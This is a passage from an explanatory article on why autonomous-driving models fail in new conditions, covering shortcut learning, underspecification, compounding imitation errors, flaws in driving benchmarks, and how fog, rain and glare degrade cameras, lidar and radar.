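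A follow-up, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020), trained a network to ignore whether the X-ray beam entered the patient from the front or the back. Results at outside hospitals improved, which suggests that models had also been using the beam's direction as a shortcut.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

A model can learn a bad rule even when a good one would score just as well. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that have equally good test scores but behave differently in other conditions. Engineers then can't use the test scores to choose between these models.

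D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines chance elements of training such as the starting weights. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary images was a poor predictor of its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

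The spread in accuracy between copies of the model depended on the kind of change, and was only 0.3 points when the researchers altered the brightness. A larger model, first trained on a much bigger collection of images, was far more accurate on pixelated images, at 55.5%, but its copies still differed. They differed most on images with altered contrast, where the standard deviation was 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary images.

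The researchers found a similar pattern in a medical model that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. They trained ten copies and tested them on images from a type of camera missing from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on those images than on the standard test set. Two copies predicted probabilities about equally accurately on every familiar camera, but their accuracy differed clearly on the new one.

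If driving models behave like these classifiers, two versions with the same test score could handle fog differently even if engineers had changed nothing related to fog. A company that retrains its software to fix one problem would then have to repeat its tests in other conditions.

### Driving models in 2026

Image models have improved greatly since the X-ray and underspecification studies, but recent driving models still depend on superficial features of an image, according to Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) in *The Constant Eye*. They took 2,304 real driving scenes and used an image generator to change their appearance while keeping the road layout and the other road users almost the same. The ten new styles included heavy rain, heavy snow, dusk, motion blur and the look of an old photograph. Since the correct path had not changed, any loss of performance should come from appearance alone.

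The scores of three end-to-end planners fell by 10.1%, 7.9% and 5.8% when they were tested on five of the styles. The score combined collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights, progress and comfort. Snow or blur may have caused some of this loss by hiding something important. But the losses shrank to between 0.7% and 1.0% when the planners' image-processing networks were replaced with DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, with its weights kept fixed. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information that a planner needed.

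Another comparison suggests that training on driving data is one source of the problem. Wang and colleagues used a smaller version of DINOv3 and either kept its weights fixed or let them change while the planner learned to drive. Both planners scored 86.4 on the original scenes. With the new appearances, the planner with fixed weights scored 84.5 and the other scored 79.9. Adjusting the vision model to the driving data had made it more dependent on how those data looked, but this could not be seen from the scores on the original scenes.

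The study does not identify which cues the planners used. The researchers suggest that the planners relied on texture, but the image generator may have introduced flaws that real rain would not. The planners were also research models that used only cameras, so the percentages are a poor guide to how a robotaxi with lidar and radar would perform. The study is still good evidence that modern driving models can depend on features of an image that should not affect where the car goes.

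### Must a model that learns correlations fail?

Findings like these support a popular argument that machine learning systems are bound to fail in new conditions:

1. Training lowers the average loss on recorded data.
2. Recorded data show which features occur together with the right answer, but not which features cause it.
3. A trained model therefore learns correlations, not causes.
4. Correlations break when conditions change.
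5. A trained model must therefore fail in new conditions.

A single shuffled dataset usually cannot reveal causes, but data from several places can offer some evidence of them. In Colored MNIST, comparing the two training sets would have shown that colour was the less stable cue. Arjovsky and colleagues regard stability across different conditions as the main feature of causation, and engineers can test for it. A cue that works equally well in Phoenix, San Francisco and Atlanta is more likely, though not certain, to work in the next city.

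The argument's main error is to assume that correlations always break. Brake lights do not make the car in front slow down. The driver's foot on the pedal causes both the light and the slowing. But the light is a reliable sign of braking at night, in rain and in every city, so a model that learns this correlation has learned something useful. Knowing a cause is not always enough, either. Pressing the brake does make a car slow down, but much less so on ice. What matters is whether the relation between a cue and the right answer stays the same in the new conditions. (A model that imitates human drivers can also mistake an effect of braking for its cause, which becomes dangerous once the model controls the car.)

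When a cue stops working, a model may get the right answer anyway by using other cues that still work. So we can conclude only that a model will do badly in new conditions to the extent that it relies on cues whose relation to the right answer has changed.

People and animals use shortcuts too. Geirhos and colleagues describe rats that found their way through a maze by smelling the paint. The rats had seemed to be telling apart subtle differences in colour, which was surprising because they see colour poorly. Students can do well on a multiple-choice exam by memorizing a chapter they don't understand. People also recognize objects faster in their usual surroundings, but unusual surroundings affect them much less than they affect neural networks. Shortcuts alone therefore can't explain why a driver copes with an unfamiliar layout of cones and a model does not. People may cope better because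 they have more cues to fall back on.

### When test accuracy predicts accuracy elsewhere

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that a better score in familiar conditions often helps a great deal in new ones. It would help little if models learned only cues that later stop working. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and measured each one's accuracy on data from the training distribution and on data that differed in some way. When they plotted one accuracy against the other, with the scales stretched near 0% and 100%, the models often fell almost exactly on a straight line.

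R², the share of the variation in accuracy on the new data that the line accounts for, was 0.996 for a new version of the ImageNet test set, 0.990 for small photographs with artificial fog, and 0.984 for satellite images from later years. Training a model for longer, or on more data from the same distribution, moved it up the line. So a model that did better on the old data also did better on the new data, by a predictable amount.

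The models were not necessarily robust, however. On many of these tests, all of them lost accuracy on the new data, and more training data of the same kind did not change how accuracy on familiar data related to accuracy on new data. Suppose one model scores 90% in familiar conditions and 75% in new ones, and another scores 95% and 84%. The model that does better in familiar conditions also does better in new ones, but both lose accuracy, by 15 and 11 percentage points. None of the tests involved driving, where a model's mistakes also affect what it sees next.

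The regularity also does not hold for some changes, such as random noise in the images. It also failed when models had to detect breast cancer in tissue samples from a hospital that had contributed no training data. Models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% accuracy, no better than chance, to 95% at the new one. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, and some models evidently depended on these details far more than others. Artificially varying the training images narrowed the range but did not eliminate it.

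These results are compatible with underspecification, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose accuracy varied widely, whereas the 50 copies of ResNet-50 had almost the same accuracy. A test score can distinguish a poor model from a good one but still be useless for choosing between two good ones. Companies deciding whether to release a new version of their driving software are usually choosing between two good models.

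Later research has looked for ways to tell when the line will hold. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) predicts models' accuracy in new conditions from how often pairs of them give the same answer. This needs no labels, so a company could record scenes in a new city and compare its driving models there before anyone had marked the right answers. But agreement can mislead if the models share a spurious cue. Several models that relied only on colour would agree on every digit in the Colored MNIST test set and be wrong about 90% of them.

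Models that score better on familiar data can even do worse on new data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the right answer, can be enough to cause this. Spurious cues make it more likely because models learn them instead of the more complex features that matter. Recordings of human driving plausibly have both problems. Drivers disagree about whether to go through a large puddle, so the "correct" responses are noisy, and every recording contains local details that are irrelevant to the decision, such as the colour of the kerbs. A driving model could therefore score higher on held-out recordings because it fits such details better, and then drive worse in a city where they differ.

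## Why do small errors grow once the system controls the car?

A driving model works in a closed loop, meaning that its actions change the inputs it receives next. If it steers slightly too far to the right, its next camera image shows the road from slightly too far to the right. A model that labels photographs, by contrast, has no influence on which photograph comes next.

### How a steering error compounds

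Many driving models learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. Most people stay near the middle of their lane, so nearly all the recorded images show the road from there. Suppose a model trained on such images is driving at 15 metres per second, about 54 km/h:

1. The model makes a small steering error that leaves the car pointing one degree to the right of the lane.
2. The car drifts to the right by about 26 cm every second. After two seconds it is half a metre off centre.
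3. The cameras now show a view that the recordings hardly contain, because the human drivers seldom let the car get there.
4. The model is less accurate on unfamiliar views, so another error becomes more likely.
5. That error takes the car still further from anything in the recordings.

A test on recorded images measures each steering error but not the errors that would follow from it. After a wrong steering angle, the next image still comes from the human's drive, with the car back in the middle of the lane. On the road, the model's own steering changes what the camera records. This produces a covariate shift, meaning that the images differ from those the model was trained on, even on a familiar street in good weather.

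### How fast the cost can grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how bad this can get. Suppose a drive consists of T decisions, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the model's action differs from the human's in the situations that the human meets. If J is the expected total cost of a drive, then

J(model) ≤ J(human) + εT²

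The limit on the extra cost is εT² because the first error can happen at any of the T decisions and can then spoil many of the decisions that follow. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the extra cost is at most 0.001 × 100² = 10. If each error affected only one decision, the limit would be εT, or 0.1. For a drive twice as long, the two limits are 40 and 0.2.

The worst case is not far below the bound. On a road where one error makes every later decision wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 decisions is about 9.5%, and the expected number of wrong decisions is about 4.9.

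Most driving is more forgiving, because a driver can usually recover from a small error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proved a better bound for such cases:

J(model) ≤ J(human) + uεT

Here u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost of the drive if the human takes over immediately afterwards. A driver can steer back from half a metre off centre within a second or two, so u is small for that error. With u = 1, the bound in the example is 0.1. But nobody can undo a collision. If one wrong action can ruin the whole drive, u can be as large as T, and the bound is again εT².

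The better bound also uses a different ε, the model's error rate in the situations that its own driving creates. A model that errs on 0.1% of the human's recordings may err far more often when the car is half a metre off centre. To benefit from the better bound, engineers need training data from the situations that the model's mistakes lead to.

### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a way to collect such data, called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). A human drives first, and engineers train a model on the recording. The model then drives, and the human gives the correct action for each situation the model reached. The engineers add these answers to the original data, train a new model on everything, and let that one drive. After several rounds, they keep the model that performs best in validation.

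One test of DAgger used a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. More laps by the human expert did not improve an ordinary imitator, because the laps were similar and did not show how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds of training with DAgger, each of which added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images, the model never fell off. In a second game, Super Mario Bros., the ordinary imitator often got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no example of what to do right next to one.

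DAgger is hard to use on public roads because an imperfect model has to drive before its mistakes can be found. A kart that falls off the track in a game can be put back, but on a street a safety driver has to take over before the worst situations develop, so the data contain few of them. People also have to label the model's driving in each round, and choosing the right steering angle for a car they aren't controlling is harder than driving it. Using a simulator removes the danger, but the model then learns from simulated streets.

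### The brake light on the dashboard

A model can also fail once it controls the car because it has learned the wrong reason for an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this with two models trained to imitate a driver. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes, and the other receives the same images with the dashboard covered.

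Braking lasts for many frames of video, and the light is on in nearly all of them, so the first model can predict braking almost perfectly from the light. It is wrong only when the driver starts to brake, which is a tiny share of the recording but the part that matters most. Once this model controls the car, the light stays off until the model brakes, and the model doesn't brake until the light comes on. The second model has less information but drives better, because it has to learn from the pedestrian in the road.

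This mistake is called causal confusion. The light is a spurious cue, but testing on held-out recordings does not reveal this, because the light also comes on when the human brakes in those. To detect the mistake, someone has to intervene, for instance by switching the light on and checking whether the system brakes.

The dashboard example is a thought experiment, but de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment compared two models, only one of which received the car's recent path.

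| | With recent path | Without recent path |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out drives (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The model with more information predicted the human's actions better but drove worse. Collision counts varied a lot, so the size of the difference in driving is uncertain. A likely explanation is that a car's recent path reveals what the driver was just doing, and drivers usually keep doing it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Engineers can't remove all the history, because a driving model needs some of it, for example to judge how fast a cyclist is approaching.

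### Cars that stay stopped

Current speed can mislead a model that imitates drivers in the same way. Suppose a driver waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records ten frames a second. The car stays stopped in about 300 frames and sets off in only one or two. A model that learns "if stopped, stay stopped" is right in more than 99% of these frames, but if it controls the car, it may never move again after stopping.

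In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found this failure in the CARLA driving simulator and named it the inertia problem. They attributed a failed drive to it if the car did not use the throttle for at least the last eight seconds before time ran out. They trained models on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, and the share of these failures rose with the amount of data. The 10-hour model did best in most tests. All the data came from one simulated town, so extra hours added many more ordinary scenes but little variety.

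Training the network to also estimate the car's speed from the image reduced the problem by encouraging it to use visual signs of when to move. In a new town with new weather, the share of successful drives rose from 66% to 90% on empty streets, but only from 13% to 24% in dense traffic. Some cars still failed to restart. These models were small by today's standards, but training a larger model on the same recordings would still reward using speed as a shortcut.

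Chance also affected which mistakes a model made. Codevilla and colleagues compared two copies that differed only in their random seed. One was more likely to hit other vehicles, while the other often stopped for no reason and ran out of time.

### Other road users

The car's actions also change what other people do. If it edges into a gap, the driver behind may brake to let it in or speed up to close the gap. If it hesitates at a junction, others may go first, and the car then has to wait for a new gap. The usual response may also differ between cities, which is a concept shift for a model that predicts where road users will go. (Waymo's failures to stop for school buses may partly be errors in predicting what children might do.)

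Prediction models lose accuracy even before such reactions occur. In one test, *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS* held back the 15% of scenes that it scored as most relevant to the car's safety, such as those in which several vehicles were about to cross its path. Averaged over five models, the error in the predicted final position rose by 11%. The share of scenes in which a predicted path came within 25 cm of another road user's actual path, which the paper counts as a collision, rose by 26%.

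For the other change, they kept unusual road layouts out of the training data. These were mostly long, straight roads with few crossings, which are simpler than the layouts in training, but the error in the final position still rose by 13%. Predicted collisions fell by 5%, probably because there was less traffic to cross.

Smaller position errors did not always mean fewer predicted collisions. In the safety test, Wayformer had the smallest position errors but a collision rate of 6.6%, while a very simple model with no information about the map or other road users had a rate of 5.3%. AutoBot had the lowest rate, 3.2%, even though this was 45% higher than its rate in the familiar scenes. Navarro and colleagues trained each model only once per test, so some of these differences may be due to chance. They also did not test a move from one city to another.

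### Why scores on recorded drives can mislead

Engineers call a test on recorded drives "open-loop", because the model's output has no effect on what it sees next. Such tests are cheap and repeatable, and researchers still rely on them. For example, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (Fang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of adjusting driving models during use, in conditions such as fog. The adjustment recovered 36% of the accuracy the models had lost in predicting the recorded path. But the models never controlled a car, so the result doesn't show how well they would have driven in fog.

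A common open-loop score is the distance between the model's planned path and the path the human took. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this distance with results on Bench2Drive. Bench2Drive is a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator, with 220 short routes and traffic that reacts to the car. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, reduced for each infraction, so that hitting a pedestrian, for example, halves the score.

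Among seven models, UniAD had the smallest distance from the human's path, 0.73 metres, but the second-lowest driving score, 37.7. Hydra-NeXt was 0.92 metres off and had the highest score, 65.9. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between distance and driving score, but the seven pairs of figures they print give −0.14. A correlation of −1 would mean that a smaller distance always went with better driving. Neither value differs significantly from zero, though seven models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

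NAVSIM gives a better open-loop score. It follows the model's plan for four seconds through a recorded scene and checks whether the car collides, leaves the road or makes too little progress. Its rank correlation with the Bench2Drive score was 0.90 across eight models. The main exception was SafeDrive, which came third on NAVSIM but fifth on Bench2Drive because it drove too cautiously. Driving a little slowly for four seconds barely affects the score, but over a whole route it can mean missing a green light, waiting through the red and running out of time.

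NAVSIM also replays the other vehicles' recorded movements whatever the car does. A car that cuts in sharply may seem safe because the vehicle behind continues as recorded, whereas a real driver might have braked or swerved. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore classes the first version of NAVSIM as an open-loop test. The second version adds artificial follow-up scenes that depend on the model's first plan.

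Open-loop scores are more useful for comparing versions of one design. Wang and colleagues note that when Waymo researchers gave one family of models more data and computing power, they found that open-loop error and closed-loop failures fell together in a regular way. The pattern did not hold across different designs.

Closed-loop tests can mislead too. *Comfortably Stuck* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer et al., 2026) found that Bench2Drive's standard controller often replaced the model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route, in some scenarios in more than half of all frames. This correction kept bringing the car back to the route, so the models never had to deal with their own accumulated steering errors. The researchers switched it off and reran two models on ten routes. They then also moved the route points closer, to about the distance used in the training data, because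 the benchmark had placed them roughly ten times as far ahead.

| | Standard test | Model's own steering | Own steering and familiar route points |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 53.4 | 19.8 | 26.1 |
| VAD | 52.4 | 52.5 | 59.3 |
| Constant speed, no sensors | 48.6 | – | – |

In the standard test, UniAD and VAD looked equally good, and neither did much better than a program that ignored its sensors and drove towards the route points at 5 metres per second. With its own steering, UniAD completed none of the ten routes successfully, while VAD's score barely changed. Ten routes are too few to rank the systems precisely, but UniAD's 34-point fall is unlikely to be due to chance.

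Aghajanzadeh and colleagues found another fault in Bench2Drive's passenger comfort score. The benchmark calculated comfort for each second of the drive, and a stationary car passed every time, so a car that stopped at a red light and never moved again would have received an excellent comfort score. Across eight models, the correlation between comfort and time spent standing still was 0.97.

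## What do rain, fog, snow and glare do to sensors and models?

In most of the failures described above, the cameras recorded what the model needed, but the model used it badly. Bad weather can remove information before it reaches the model, and training can't bring that information back. It also makes familiar things look different, as a layer of snow does to a parked car, and training can help with that. How much each effect matters depends on the sensor.

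### Cameras

Fog droplets scatter light out of the path between an object and the camera, and scatter daylight from elsewhere into it. Koschmieder's law describes the result for an object at distance d:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−αd)

Here I is the brightness the camera records, J is the object's brightness in clear air and A is the brightness of the fog. The extinction coefficient α measures how quickly the fog removes light with distance. As the distance d grows, t approaches zero and every object fades to the brightness of the fog. The contrast between a grey car and the grey road beside it shrinks by the factor t, and once it is smaller than the camera's own noise, the car can no longer be distinguished from the road in the image.

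Visibility V is usually defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5% of its clear-air value. That means exp(−αV) = 0.05, so α is about 3/V. If visibility is 50 metres, α is about 0.06 per metre.

Glare also removes information, because each camera pixel can register only a limited amount of light. When light from a low sun exceeds that limit, the pixel gives its maximum value whatever is in front of it. A shorter exposure can recover the bright area but darkens everything else.

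Wet roads cause several problems. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) contains recordings from a car following another vehicle at 20 to 30 metres on wet surfaces, at speeds of 50 to 130 km/h. In some images the wiper covers part of the view, and in others spray blurs it. Sunlight reflecting off the road sometimes overexposes the part of the image where the vehicle ahead should be. At night, a wet road reflects headlights and traffic lights like a mirror. Snow covers lane markings, and a film of water makes them fade because it stops most of the light from a car's headlights that their small glass beads normally send back towards the car.

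### Lidar

A lidar pulse has to cross the fog twice, so the return from an object at distance R, relative to clear air, is exp(−2αR). With visibility of 50 metres and an object 40 metres away, it is

exp(−2 × 0.06 × 40) = exp(−4.8) ≈ 0.8%

Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated fog at three densities. The two formulas give these values for an object at 40 metres:

| Visibility | α per metre | Camera contrast remaining | Lidar return remaining |
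|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.018 | 49% | 24% |
| 100 m | 0.03 | 30% | 9% |
| 50 m | 0.06 | 9% | 0.8% |

The lidar calculation assumes that the fog is equally dense along the path and that it weakens the infrared laser as much as visible light. It also assumes that scattered light is lost and that clear air absorbs nothing. Real fog is patchy, and none of these assumptions holds exactly.

A lidar can still detect some weak returns. In clear air, the return from a surface that fills the beam falls with the square of the distance, so a lidar that can just detect a car at 120 metres gets nine times that signal from the same car at 40 metres. But the fog divides the signal by about 120, so the lidar can no longer detect the car. Its range in this fog would be about 26 metres. A more powerful lidar, with a range of 200 metres in clear air, would reach only about 31 metres.

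Lidar's measured range in tests is similar to its range in simulation. *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, a review, cites tests in which lidar recorded no points beyond 20 metres when visibility was 50 metres. In the simulation by Panwar and colleagues, almost no returns came from beyond 36 metres.

Fog also creates false points, because the droplets reflect some of the lidar pulse. Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues (2021), in *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection*, describe how the peak of the fog's return can exceed the peak of the object's. The lidar then reports a point in the fog, closer than the object, and a car might brake for it. The strength of these false returns depends on droplet size as well as visibility, and *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) criticises simulations that account only for visibility.

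Rain has fewer and larger drops than fog and usually interferes less with sensors. In tests cited by *Multimodal Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Vehicles*, very heavy rain of 45 mm per hour cut the distance at which lidar recognised objects by about 30% and the number of valid points by 45%. *Sensors in Self-Driving Vehicles* gives a larger loss for much lighter rain, with range falling from 2 km to 1.2 km at 2 mm per hour. These figures can both be right, because the loss builds up with every metre and 2 km is much further than a car's lidar normally has to reach. The difference shows why *From Modality Performance to Graceful Degradation* calls the claim that a sensor "works in rain" incomplete unless it comes with the drop sizes, the distance and the material of the target.

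Snowflakes return lidar pulses as well, and snow can build up on the sensor's window and block it.

### Radar

A car's radar usually operates at 77 GHz, with a wavelength of about 4 mm. Fog has little effect on it because fog droplets are only 1 to 40 thousandths of a millimetre across, and waves hardly scatter from particles much smaller than their wavelength. Fog weakens lidar greatly because lidar's wavelengths are close to the size of the droplets. Raindrops can be a few millimetres across, and heavy rain does affect radar. According to *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving*, it produces short-range clutter that the software has to filter out.

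Radar's long wavelength also limits the detail it can provide. The narrowest beam an antenna can form has an angle of roughly the wavelength divided by the antenna's width. For a wavelength of 0.4 cm and an antenna 10 cm wide, this is 0.4 cm / 10 cm = 0.04 radians, which makes the beam 2 metres wide at a distance of 50 metres. A person standing beside a parked van may therefore merge with it in the radar data. If the person is moving, radar can separate the two because it measures speed directly. Radar can't tell a red light from a green one or detect painted lines.

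### Lost information and unfamiliar appearance

Researchers need the same scene with and without fog to measure how much of the lost accuracy training can recover, but real weather almost never provides this. Panwar and colleagues therefore used the CARLA simulator to create 666 scenes of 20 seconds each, with one clear and three foggy versions of every scene. They then tested a camera-based vehicle detector, scoring it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the detector finds more vehicles with fewer false alarms. A detector trained and tested on clear images scored 0.692. The table gives the scores in fog.

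| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Same detector, after software removed the fog (best method) | Trained on foggy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.559 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

In the densest fog, the detector trained on clear images lost 61% of its score. Training on fog recovered most of that loss, so the vehicles were still visible in the images and the main problem was their unfamiliar appearance. At 100 metres' visibility, the detector trained on fog even did slightly better than the original did in clear air. The researchers attribute this to the fog fading the background without hiding any of the scored vehicles, which were all within 100 metres.

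Removing the fog with software recovered only 40% to 50% of the loss. Panwar and colleagues attribute the shortfall to information that the fog had destroyed, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the detector trained on fog did much better on the same images. The software probably distorted faint traces of vehicles that the fog-trained detector could use. A neural network adapted to this fog produced images far closer to the clear originals than a 2009 method did, but the detector didn't find vehicles any better in them.

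The results for lidar were quite different. A lidar detector trained in light fog scored 0.913 in light fog and 0.755 in dense fog. Training in dense fog instead raised the second score only to 0.764, and the best mixture of densities raised it to 0.783. Most of the loss was therefore missing information. (Small differences between these scores mean little, because the researchers picked the best version of each model using the test scenes.)

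The same formulas generated the fog in the training and test images, so training would probably help less with real fog. The simulation also left out pedestrians, who are smaller than cars and easier to miss.

A car can still slow down when information is missing. Suppose it takes one second to react and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared on a wet road. If it can see 50 metres ahead, it can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. If it relies on a lidar that reaches only 26 metres, it has to stay below about 43 km/h to stop within that range.

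### Which changes do the most damage?

Older robustness tests mostly measured how well models recognised things in pictures, rather than how well they drove. ImageNet-C, from 2019, added artificial noise, blur and weather to ordinary photographs. ACDC followed in 2021 with 4,006 real images taken at night or in fog, rain or snow, each paired with a clear view of the same place.

Mallak and Maalouf did test this in their study of five changing factors. They used VISTA, a simulator that turns recordings of real drives into scenes a model can steer through. They ran 100 test drives in the training conditions and 100 in each new set of conditions, with each drive lasting under seven seconds. The table shows how much performance fell compared with the training conditions.

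| Change | Loss of performance |
|---|---|
| Dry to rain | 7% |
| Cars to animals | 10% |
| Day to night | 31% |
| Rural to urban | 31% |
| Rural to urban, day to night | 29% |
| Rural to urban, dry to rain, cars to animals | 22% |
| Autumn to summer, day to night | 69% |
| Spring to summer, day to night | 81% |
| Spring to summer, day to night, cars to animals | 83% |

Performance fell most when the season and time of day both changed, but cities were no harder at night than by day, possibly because of street lighting.

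The seasonal figures are less reliable than they look. The paper describes the 31% losses as its largest for a single change, but also reports losses of 85% from autumn to spring and 67% from night to day. Its autumn model appears to have been trained on only one drive and its spring model on five, compared with 14 for the main summer model, so some of the largest losses may reflect a lack of training data. Because VISTA uses recorded drives, the road may also change with the season.

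Training in bad weather helped, but much less when three conditions changed than when one did. With five training drives each, a model trained in winter snow succeeded 98% of the time when one condition differed from training, compared with 65% for a model trained in summer. With three differences, the figures were 40% and 36%. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because changing one condition of a snowy winter day produces different test conditions from changing one condition of a dry summer day.

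Wang and colleagues avoided the problem of different roads in navdream, their set of real driving scenes with altered appearances. The three planners that lost between 6% and 10% of their scores there failed in different ways:

- LTF, which calculates a single path, left the road more often. Its score for staying on the drivable area fell from 92.4 to 87.5, and its score for avoiding collisions fell from 97.8 to 94.7.
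- DiffusionDrive, which refines a rough path in several steps, also left the road more often, and its score for staying on it fell from 94.4 to 90.0.
- GTRS-Dense, which chooses from a large set of candidate paths, mostly stayed on the road but made less progress. Its progress score fell from 81.8 to 75.9, and in one scene it planned to barely move.

The overall scores don't show this difference. The scores for obeying traffic lights hardly changed, so the planners could still partly interpret the images.

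Training on five of the artificial styles reduced the losses on the other five to between 3% and 5%. Using fixed, general-purpose image features did even better. The published results are averages over the five styles, so they don't show whether heavy snow was worse than heavy rain. They also can't show the effect of water on a real lens.

### What happens when a sensor is damaged?

A car with several kinds of sensor can make up for one that is failing, but only if its software gives that sensor less weight. Tao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation*, tested this in CARLA on 36 routes averaging 1.5 km. They damaged the sensor data throughout each drive, for example by adding mud or flare to the camera images or deleting a sector of the lidar data. The table gives driving scores, which work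 much like those in Bench2Drive.

| | Camera damaged | Lidar damaged | Both damaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged sensor alone | 18.4 | 16.8 | – |
| Camera and lidar with equal weights | 14.7 | 16.2 | 10.8 |
| TransFuser | 32.1 | 36.4 | 24.5 |
| VG-SAF | 42.6 | 44.9 | 38.2 |

Adding an undamaged sensor with equal weight did not help. TransFuser learns how to combine the two sensors, but its weights don't depend directly on the quality of the data. VG-SAF, the researchers' own system, estimates how badly each region of the data is damaged and gives the more damaged regions less weight. Scores varied by about five to seven points, so the small differences between the first two rows may be due to chance.

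VG-SAF's advantage is harder to judge because it was trained on the same kinds of sensor damage used in the test, although on other routes and sometimes at lower severity. The comparison also has no scores for undamaged sensors, so it doesn't show how much the damage reduced performance.

In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) used real weather, mainly from K-Radar, a dataset of 58 recordings with camera, lidar and a type of radar that also measures height. They sorted the recordings by how much rain, snow or fog obscured the camera's view. They added a camera to an existing detector that used lidar and radar. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how well it located cars in a top-down view.

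| | Clear camera image | Partly obscured | Fully obscured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| With camera added | 80.2 | 78.1 | 55.6 |
| With camera added and unreliable regions suppressed | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

The camera improved detection when its view was clear but worsened it when the image showed nothing useful. Suppressing unreliable parts of the image prevented this and made partly obscured images useful. When the image was fully obscured, the improved system only matched the detector without a camera.

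Real recordings are also an imperfect way to measure the effect of weather, because places and traffic change along with it. The lidar and radar detector scored 89.7 in fog but 76.8 in normal weather, presumably because the foggy recordings contained easier scenes. Its lowest score was 53.8, in heavy snow.

Adding radar doesn't always help much either. When Panwar and colleagues added simulated radar to a camera and lidar detector, its score rose by only about 0.01 at each fog density, and the gain was smallest in the densest fog. But their radar faced forwards, and only 43% of the nearby vehicles were in its field of view.

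### Are cameras enough?

Tesla relies on cameras alone. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, argues that people drive using their eyes, so a car with cameras and good enough software should be able to drive too. He also argues that lidar and radar can make a car less safe, because their readings sometimes conflict with the cameras' and the software then has to choose which to use. Cameras are also cheap, which lets Tesla put them in every car it sells and collect driving data from a very large fleet.

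The fusion experiments support part of Musk's argument. A poor combination of sensors can be worse than fewer sensors, and an extra one takes computing power. Adding a camera and the reliability estimates slowed Park and colleagues' detector from 5.4 to 4.2 frames per second. But the camera was the sensor that caused trouble in their test, and the software could learn when to ignore it. A car with only cameras doesn't have to resolve disagreements between different kinds of sensor, but it has no other kind to use when the cameras fail.

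Human drivers show that vision can be enough in principle, but a particular set of cameras may not be as good as human eyes. A fixed camera can't lower a sun visor or lean to see past a dirty patch of windscreen, as a driver can. In CleanTechnica's *Tesla’s Camera & Weather Problem Is Serious*, Zachary Shahan, who has owned a Tesla for more than six years, describes low sun blinding the cameras and rain making the pictures on the car's screen useless. This is one critic's experience, and the software may be able to use details that he can't see on the screen. But NHTSA is also investigating crashes in which Tesla's system failed to recognise poor visibility or warned the driver too late.

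Waymo and other developers that add lidar and radar argue that different sensors fail in different conditions. If a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of objects for unrelated reasons, both miss the same object only 0.25% of the time. At night and in glare, cameras and lidars fail for largely unrelated reasons, because lidar supplies its own light. Park and colleagues found that in real weather, adding lidar to a detector that used camera and radar raised the overall score from 41.5 to 66.4, and the score in heavy snow from 40.4 to 49.1.

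Lidar helps less in fog, because the droplets that hide an object from the camera also hide it from the lidar. Radar can still detect the object, but with too little detail to replace the other two. On this evidence, the case for adding lidar and radar is stronger than the case for cameras alone, at least for a car with no human watching the road. But the evidence doesn't show how Tesla's and Waymo's cars compare, since none of these experiments tested either company's software.

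## Why did robotaxis drive into floodwater and closed roadworks?

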